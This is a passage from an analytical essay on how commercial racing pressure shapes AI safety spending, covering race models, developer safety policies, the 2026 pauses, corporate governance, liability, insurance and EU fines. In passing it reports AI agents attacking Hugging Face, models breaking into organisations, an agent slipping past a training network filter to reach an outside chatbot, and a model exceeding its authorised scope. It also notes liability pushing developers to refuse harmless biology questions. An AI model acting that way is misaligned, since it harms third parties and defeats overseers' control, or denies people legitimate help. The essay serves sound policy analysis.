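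Developers face the same choice every year, so they can also punish each other for skipping safety. Suppose that in the first table each pays for safety until the other skips it, and then both skip forever. A gains $17 in the first year it skips but loses $6 in every later year, so it will keep paying if the interest rate is below about 35%. If B takes two years to notice, the limit falls to about 16%. Such agreements therefore depend heavily on how quickly rivals can detect a breach.

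### What makes cooperation easier

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that help developers cooperate: high trust, shared upside, shared downside, low exposure and low advantage. The last four correspond to amounts in the first table. Shared upside is the $40 that each developer earns when both pay, and shared downside is how much worse off they are when both skip and earn $34. Exposure is the risk of earning only $17 by paying alone. Advantage is the temptation to earn $57 by skipping alone.

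Trust doesn't help in the first table, because A would skip even if it were certain that B would pay. Trust matters if something, such as the threat of a scandal, reduces the profit from skipping alone from $57 to $38. A then prefers to do whatever B does, and will pay only if it is at least about 89% sure that B will pay. If paying alone earned $30 instead of $17, A would need to be only 67% sure. Raising a careful developer's profit when it pays alone can therefore do as much good as persuading it that its rivals are careful.

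Askell and colleagues also think that people can mistake AI development for a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They recommend correcting this belief and the belief that developers can safely ignore the risks. Correcting these beliefs would help if the real payoffs resemble the second table but managers think they resemble the first. If the payoffs do resemble the first table, managers who understand them perfectly will still skip.

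### Races with a prize for finishing first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published the best-known model of an AI race in 2016. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it, each developer has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety work slows a developer down, so the one with the highest c − s wins. If there is a disaster, everyone gets nothing. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and the others each get 1 − e, where e, called enmity, is how much worse losing is than winning.

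If the developers know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead, d. The runner-up can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − d, which is also roughly what the runner-up can expect to gain by winning. If it stays behind, it expects (1 − e)s. It has no reason to overtake as long as:

(1 − e)s ≥ s − d

**s ≤ d / e**

The leader wants to avoid disaster too, so it chooses the highest safety level that keeps it in front. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, that level is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity were 0.5, meaning that losing was half as bad, the leader could double its safety level to 0.4. At that lower enmity, a lead of 0.5 would let it be completely safe.

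More competitors usually mean a smaller lead. If each developer's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the leader's average lead is a third with two developers and a sixth with five. Armstrong and colleagues also found that danger rises as developers learn more about each other's capabilities.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that each developer chooses once, that more safety always means slower development, that buyers don't care about safety, and that only the winner's safety matters. The model fits a final race to build an economy-transforming AI better than it fits today's market, where several developers sell AI systems at the same time and the one in second place can also cause a disaster.

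Newer models let developers adjust as they go. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies choose how fast to advance while both face the same risk of disaster. They can race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to maintain. Armstrong and colleagues found nearly the opposite about information. In a single race, knowing that a rival is close encourages a developer to take risks, but over a longer period developers can't respond to a breach they don't know about.

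*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates the incentive to race into three parts: developers' impatience for future benefits, their indifference to the risk they impose on others, and the prize for being first. This matters for policy because a developer with no rivals would have no race to win but could still be impatient.

Researchers have also tested how people behave in simulated AI races. In the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a company advances 1 step each round if it chooses Safe or 1.5 if it chooses Unsafe. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round. Each Unsafe choice earns more in that round but raises the chance that the company loses everything at the end. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people tended to copy their opponent's previous choice and were more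 likely to choose Unsafe when they were behind. Players in a game don't answer to customers or colleagues, so the experiment can't show how often companies would do this. But it suggests that a developer that has fallen behind is the most likely to cut safety, and that the others may follow.

### Rivals in the written policies

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it releases a model with "High" capabilities, and to have safeguards in place even while it is developing a "Critical" model. But OpenAI also wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

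Before adjusting its safety requirements in response to a rival, OpenAI said it would confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause allowing such adjustments drew criticism.

The clause means OpenAI wouldn't have to remain the only careful developer. The public acknowledgment constrains OpenAI, because customers and officials would hear that it had lowered its standards. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds. If a rival has already released a model that helps people build weapons, a second such model may add little to the danger, so the condition is easiest to meet when the rival has been most reckless. If every developer had a similar clause, one careless release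 could lower standards across the industry. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI may therefore replace the 2025 wording.

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) defined levels of capability and the protections each would require. Anthropic originally committed to pausing training if a model reached a certain level before the required protections were ready. Version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment.

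Anthropic argues in its new policy that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reports. According to Firstpost, Anthropic also pointed out that governments had come to care more about competitiveness and growth than about safety. Anthropic thought its old promise would leave it in the position shown as $17 in the first table.

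Critics responded that Anthropic had kept the right to judge its own decisions. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that it had replaced hard commitments with "reasonable-to-us arguments" that a model's benefits exceed its risks. He still gave Anthropic credit for dropping the promise openly instead of quietly breaking it later. A promise to pause is also most valuable when rivals are racing, yet Kaplan gave that situation as a reason to drop it.

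Kaplan's argument is strong if a pause would make Anthropic fall behind the leading developers, and much weaker if it would only shorten its lead. The policy didn't establish which was more likely. Anthropic was still one of the leading developers nine months later, when it announced a six-week delay that no rule required, but a six-week delay is much easier to survive than an open-ended pause.

### The pauses of 2026

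OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training or releases in the second half of 2026, mostly after something had gone wrong.

| When | What the developer did | What had happened before |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28 | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and GPT-6 Astra was close to the Critical threshold for cyber risk |
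| August | Anthropic halted external cybersecurity tests, paused riskier training environments for several weeks and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work | It had found that its models broke into three organisations |
| September | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent had got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot |
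| September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| October | Anthropic disclosed a delay to its next model | No incident, according to Amodei |

The August measures responded to failures that the public already knew about. If OpenAI had carried on and its agents had attacked somebody else, it would have faced angrier customers and officials, so a developer interested only in profit might have paused as well. Still, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that OpenAI has increasingly had to make such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

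Safeguards that remain after public attention fades are better evidence that a developer accepts the cost, because it has to keep paying for them. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, far more than the 1% that Anthropic's newest classifiers add, although the two systems guard against different dangers. On November 18, OpenAI also published rules for models in development, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Under these rules, training takes place without an internet connection, work stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, and staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

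OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra looks more like a commercial sacrifice for safety than the August pause does, because the company found the problem before any customer did. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason not to sell the model, especially so soon after Hugging Face, because an agent that exceeds its authority could damage a customer's files. Outsiders don't know how serious the problem was, so they can't tell whether a developer that cared only about its customers would have released the model.

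StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, "proactively, to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He added that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay could be a large part of a developer's lead.

But outsiders can't easily check this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that they never saw the original November date and won't see the day training starts. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on November 9. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between stages of training. Even Tech Trenches believes there was some delay, because Anthropic mentioned it in its prospectus,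 where a false statement carries legal risk.

The delay may also do little to slow AI down. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. But Anthropic wanted the six weeks mainly to improve security and alignment, so it's fairer to judge the delay by whether the next model is harder to steal and better behaved. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of chips.

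Anthropic has also taken a less publicised step that could matter more for the speed of AI development. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research that makes future models more capable. Lifland estimates that if developers kept doing this as AI takes over more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what qualifies, so here too it has a temptation to relabel other work as safety research.

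### Calls to slow down together

In September, Amodei had called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for the whole industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

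He proposed three steps: outside evaluators who work inside each company with employee-level access, common safety standards and limits on speed among developers in democratic countries, and coordination with other governments, including China's. Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, whatever its rivals did. The evaluators could also make the other two steps workable, because broken agreements would be discovered sooner.

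Even developers that want to delay their products together would find it difficult, because such an agreement between competitors can break antitrust law, which exists to stop companies from limiting supply together. Amodei suggested that governments grant narrow exemptions for safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*.

Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and supported access for independent evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, also responded favourably. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous but noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. A limit that applies to everyone helps whoever is ahead stay ahead. Amodei could still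 be right about the danger, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model a secure lead allows the leader to be careful. But rivals have good reason to want someone other than Anthropic to set the limit.

By the end of November, Anthropic was working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI had committed to doing the same. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that developers haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. This weakens the most important part of the plan, because evaluators without full access may miss a breach.

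On November 30, OpenAI proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and requiring proof of adequate safeguards before each new level of capability. It also began publishing its models' progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI calls perplexity the closest thing it has to a model's IQ. Publishing this progress could help developers trust each other, as Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest, or it could show them exactly when they have fallen behind and tempt them to cut corners on safety.

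### The race to the top

Anthropic's leaders have long argued that competition can improve safety through what Amodei calls a "race to the top". One developer shows that a careful practice is possible, publishes the method and benefits from doing so, which gives others a reason to copy it. In effect, this turns the first payoff table into the second. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei explains that the term doesn't mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

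He writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Embedded evaluators are one example, since Anthropic committed to them on its own and OpenAI followed. The argument holds even if everyone acts out of self-interest. Without a careful developer at the frontier, candidates and customers would have nothing to compare the others with.

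The main objection is that a developer has to race in order to lead. Amodei admits that the approach works better for a company in the lead and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore pushes its rivals towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and he considers even its best practices "woefully inadequate". If Anthropic's example cut the chance of disaster from 10% to 8%, but the extra speed added 3 percentage points, the chance would rise to 11% overall. Nobody can measure either effect well. Amodei also says that the approach works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, which makes the extra speed harder to justify.

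Hiring and publicity also reward practices that candidates and reporters can see, so rivals may copy practices such as embedding an evaluator or publishing a risk report while neglecting an expensive test that outsiders don't know about. Mowshowitz adds that some candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much recruits care about it.

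Another defence of staying in the race is that somebody else would do it worse. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post reasons that if AI has an 80% chance of going well when a careful developer leads and 60% when anyone else does, the careful developer shouldn't stop alone. The argument is sound if the numbers are right and stopping wouldn't slow the others down. But several developers can each believe they are the careful one, and then all of them keep racing.

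Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But Amodei doesn't expect example and competition to be enough. According to UA.News, he wrote that the only way to ensure widespread compliance is "to enshrine it in law".

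## Ownership, liability and audits as protection against commercial pressure

A law like the one Amodei wants would bind every developer. Until governments pass one, how much each company spends on safety depends heavily on who controls it and who can make it pay for the harm it causes.

### What directors must balance

Anthropic's legal form lets its directors choose safety over profit. As a Delaware public benefit corporation, it must balance the interests of its shareholders and the people it affects with its stated public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic warned investors it could delay or abandon business opportunities because of this purpose.

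The law doesn't tell directors how much weight to give each interest. If they turned down a profitable launch because they thought the model was dangerous, shareholders would struggle to win a lawsuit against them. But directors who went ahead with the launch would probably be just as well protected, because Delaware courts accept almost any balance that informed directors without a personal stake could sensibly approve.

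Only shareholders can sue directors over how they balance competing interests. At a listed company, they must own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, the threshold was about 24,000 shares, which an investor who cared about safety could afford. Somebody harmed by a model could not sue under this duty, however badly the directors had neglected outsiders.

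### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic divides control between its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company.

| Who | What they control | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Seven founders | 50.1% of general shareholder votes | Elect the trust's four directors |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | Dismiss the chief executive or set strategy directly |
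| Public shareholders | At most 49.9% of general votes | Outvote the founders |
| Employees | Votes on a few limited matters | Vote their special shares on ordinary business |
| Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | Generally no votes on their special shares | Elect directors with those shares |

The founders hold their 50.1% through a single special share, and issuing more stock doesn't dilute it. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so four of them can decide. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) adds that if the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. If fewer than three founders remain for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the share.

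The trustees can't order Anthropic to delay a model, but they could replace their four directors with people willing to vote for a delay or to dismiss Amodei. That is a drastic step, and it helps only if the trustees learn about the danger in time.

It is less clear who can overrule the trust. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an account by people who helped design it, describes how a large majority of shareholders can override the trustees, with the required majority growing over time. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the blogger loops (2026) examined the company's charter before the listing, found no such override, and presumed that it was in the trust agreement, which isn't public. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust is weakest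 when founders and staff, who both own a great deal of stock, agree on a risky launch.

Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body. In October its four trustees were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They may be well suited to resisting commercial pressure, but they would need others to tell them whether a model was safe.

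The founders also have a financial interest in the share price. Amodei owns about 245 million shares, worth roughly $26 billion at the closing price on November 30. If a safety decision cut the price by 10%, he would lose $2.6 billion on paper. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but even on the remaining fifth Amodei would lose about $520 million. Voting control allows the founders to accept such a loss, but they may not want to.

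### How OpenAI differs

OpenAI reorganised its business in October 2025 as a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California set conditions before agreeing not to oppose the change. When deciding on safety and security matters, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, and a safety committee can stop a release.

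On paper, this is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance several interests, and public officials can enforce it. But nearly the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company when the change took effect. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation, he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to loosen the agreement.

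OpenAI's history suggests that formal control can give way under pressure. In November 2023 its board, which had no duty to increase shareholders' profits, used its clear authority to dismiss Altman. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts that he was back within five days, after Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff, many of whom held valuable equity, pressed for his return. Most of the directors who had removed him soon left.

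Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, assured worried investors and clients at the time that the same thing couldn't happen there. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could see it happening (*After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). Hadfield seems to have the better argument, because Anthropic's structure is different but still depends on staff who could leave and investors who could refuse it more money.

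### Control without enough cash

Even founders whom nobody can outvote have to meet their company's financial commitments. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion of its long-term purchase commitments and leases within 12 months. Its cash, including about $105 billion from the listing and a private share sale, covers only a little over a quarter of all these commitments and leases. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or new investors.

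Shareholders can put pressure on Anthropic without winning a vote, by selling their shares. If the company needs to raise $50 billion when its shares cost $100, it has to issue 500 million new ones. If investors who dislike its safety policy have sold until the price is $50, it has to issue a billion, which leaves existing shareholders, including the founders and staff, with a smaller part of the company.

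Business partners have influence too. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that about 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through marketplaces run by cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Partners that large can bargain hard without a seat on the board. They wouldn't necessarily use that power against safety, since a scandal could hurt their own business, but if they did, the founders' special share would offer no protection.

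The share also doesn't protect Anthropic from rivals. Anthropic replaced its data retention rule because of customers, not shareholders. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure" over the pace of training and release (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). He may mean it, but founders who believe the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier have a reason to keep up with OpenAI even if no investor asks them to.

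### Making the developer pay for outsiders' losses

Liability changes the developer's own costs, so it can work even if the people in charge care only about profit. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and prevents an accident that has a 1% yearly chance of doing $5 billion of damage to outsiders, which saves them an average of $50 million a year. Without liability, the developer gets none of that saving and may drop the safeguard. If it has to compensate victims in full, dropping the safeguard would save it $10 million a year but add an average of $50 million a year in compensation.

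But victims must prove their case. If they could trace the accident to the developer and win in court only one time in ten, the developer's expected liability would be $5 million, and dropping the safeguard would again be profitable. This is a serious problem for misuse, which is often hard to trace to a particular model.

Courts are only starting to hear such arguments. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) mentions a lawsuit in which a coalition of advocacy groups accuses Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. A claim about possible harm is harder to fit into ordinary liability law than one about harm that has already happened.

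Even a perfect court can't collect more than the developer has. With p as the yearly chance of an accident:

expected liability = p × (the damage or what the developer can pay, whichever is smaller)

Suppose a disaster would do $10 trillion of damage to outsiders and has a 0.01% chance of happening each year. Their expected loss is $1 billion a year. A developer that could pay at most $1 trillion would have an expected liability of $100 million a year. It would turn down a safeguard costing $300 million a year, even though the safeguard was worth more than three times that to everyone else. A small company that hosts an open-weight model and has $10 million in assets would have an expected liability of $1,000 a year.

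Lawyers call a defendant that can't pay damages "judgment-proof". The term usually describes people with no money, but a large enough disaster could make even a trillion-dollar company judgment-proof. Liability therefore works well to discourage accidents that cost millions or a few billion dollars, but poorly for the catastrophes that worry safety researchers most. Courts could partly make up for this by awarding more than the actual damage after a smaller accident that nearly became a much larger one, but they would have to estimate how close it came.

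### What insurance can add

Insurance can make a developer pay every year for the risk of a disaster that its managers might otherwise ignore because it could be ten years away. Suppose a developer wants cover for $1 billion of damage. If the yearly chance of a claim is 1%, the insurer needs to charge at least $10 million a year. If better safeguards cut the chance to 0.2%, the insurer could charge $2 million, saving the developer $8 million a year.

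An insurer can offer a discount for safeguards only if it can check them. If it can't, it has to charge careful and careless developers the same, and an insured developer has less reason to be careful than one that would pay for accidents itself.

Insurance against the worst AI accidents may not be available at any price. Anthropic warned investors that even the whole insurance industry might lack the "capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that the company also called the market for insuring AI risks "nascent and evolving" and said it might not get some cover on reasonable terms. The wording alone doesn't prove that insurers would refuse, because a company has a legal reason to list every danger in a prospectus.

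Insurers' behaviour suggests the same. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 American states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Some newer policies do cover AI, but they cover either only a named model used for its declared purpose or only systems whose behaviour the customer can explain, which would be hard to do for any frontier model.

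Insurance already fell short for ordinary lawsuits. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, citing an October 2025 Financial Times report, put OpenAI's insurance for emerging AI risks at about $300 million. At the time, Anthropic was paying part of a $1.5 billion settlement with its own money. Both companies were considering setting aside investors' money for future claims.

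A developer that pays for its own accidents still has good reason to prevent those whose damage it can afford to cover, but no outsider inspects its safeguards and puts a price on them. When an accident would cost more than the developer can pay, neither the developer nor an insurer has enough at stake.

### Fines and market bans

The EU's AI Act allows regulators to fine developers before an accident happens. It requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU amended the Act in July, but the main delays apply to AI systems used for high-risk purposes such as hiring.

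Three percent is a large sum, but it may not be enough. If a developer with $100 of revenue saves $3 by skipping required safety work for a year and then pays a $3 fine, it breaks even only if the Commission is certain to catch it. With a 50% chance of detection, the expected fine is $1.50 and skipping the work pays. In general, a fine of F deters a saving of D only when:

**detection chance × F ≥ D**

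Savings that continue for years make this worse. If the developer skips the work for three years before the Commission catches it and then pays a single $3 fine, it has saved $9. Even if detection were certain, the fine would then deter the developer from skipping the work only if doing so saved no more than $1 a year.

Rapid growth weakens fines as well, because the Commission bases them on the previous year's revenue. Anthropic had revenue of about $4.5 billion in 2025, so the largest fine it could have received in 2026, at 3%, was roughly $135 million. That is 0.4% of its $33.2 billion in revenue for the first nine months of 2026. A developer whose revenue had stopped growing could be fined the full 3% of its current annual revenue.

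The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market, which could cost far more than the fine. Suppose a developer earns 20% of its revenue in the EU at a gross margin of 85%. A one-year ban would cost it $17 of gross profit per $100 of worldwide revenue, or $20 including the fine.

| Yearly detection chance | Largest yearly saving a 3% fine deters | Largest yearly saving the fine and a one-year ban deter |
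|---|---|---|
| 100% | $3.00 | $20.00 |
| 50% | $1.50 | $10.00 |
| 10% | $0.30 | $2.00 |
| 1% | $0.03 | $0.20 |

With the ban, a 15% chance of detection would be enough to protect a safeguard that costs $3. But the developer has to believe the ban would be imposed. Once hospitals and banks rely on a model, withdrawing it would harm them too, so a developer might reasonably bet that the Commission would settle for a fine. A ban on a single model would also cost the developer less than the figure in the table if customers could switch to an older model from the same developer.

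### Audits

Audits make cuts in safety easier to detect. If they raised the chance of detection from 10% to 50%, a fine of 3% of revenue would deter cuts that save up to $1.50 per $100 of revenue, instead of 30 cents. Doubling the chance of detection deters as much as doubling the fine, without the risk that a larger fine would bankrupt the developer.

Illinois will require audits of AI developers from 2028. That is more than a year away, and models change so fast that developers could release several new generations without audits before then. How much the audits achieve will depend on who chooses the auditor and what the auditor checks. An auditor that a developer picks and pays has a reason to be lenient, because it wants to be hired again. If the auditor checks only whether a developer follows its own safety policy, the developer can pass by weakening the policy. For example, after Anthropic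 dropped its commitment to pause training, an auditor would have had no broken promise to report if Anthropic had kept training.

The White House accord of September 29, 2026 also relies on auditors, but it is voluntary. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor and create a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. In October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", which gives the government someone to follow up on the promises but doesn't make them law.

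A company that signs and then cuts corners therefore risks little more than embarrassment. The accord could still be useful inside a company. Directors chosen by Anthropic's trust can only act on what they know. An auditor who reports to a board committee, or an evaluator embedded in the company, might give them information that managers would rather withhold.

### What these measures cost

Each of these protections can also do damage. The founders' control of Anthropic makes it hard for shareholders to force a dangerous launch, but also hard for them to stop one. Liability can lead developers to block harmless questions from biologists, because they get sued for dangerous answers and not for unhelpful refusals. It can also discourage safety research, because an internal report that warns engineers a model might help build a weapon could later help a lawyer prove that the developer knew about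 the risk.

Audits and reporting rules cost money whether or not they reduce risk. A developer might spend $10 million documenting tests it already ran without making any model safer. The people who write those documents are often the ones who would otherwise look for new dangers. Rules also shift effort towards whatever an auditor can check, and a checklist written in 2026 may omit the most serious risk of 2028.

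These costs are hardest on small companies. An audit that costs $2 million would take 20% of the revenue of a company with $10 million in sales, compared with less than 0.01% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. The EU's €15 million limit on fines equals 75% of turnover for a company that takes in €20 million, although the Commission has to keep its fines proportionate. If such costs drive small companies out, the large developers have fewer rivals and higher margins, which may be one reason they accept regulation.

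Exempting small companies would avoid this, but it would leave out many of the hosts that sell access to open-weight models at close to cost. These hosts have the strongest reason to drop a safeguard and the least to lose in court. A better rule would spare small companies most of the paperwork but still require the few most important safeguards, such as a classifier that blocks help with biological weapons.
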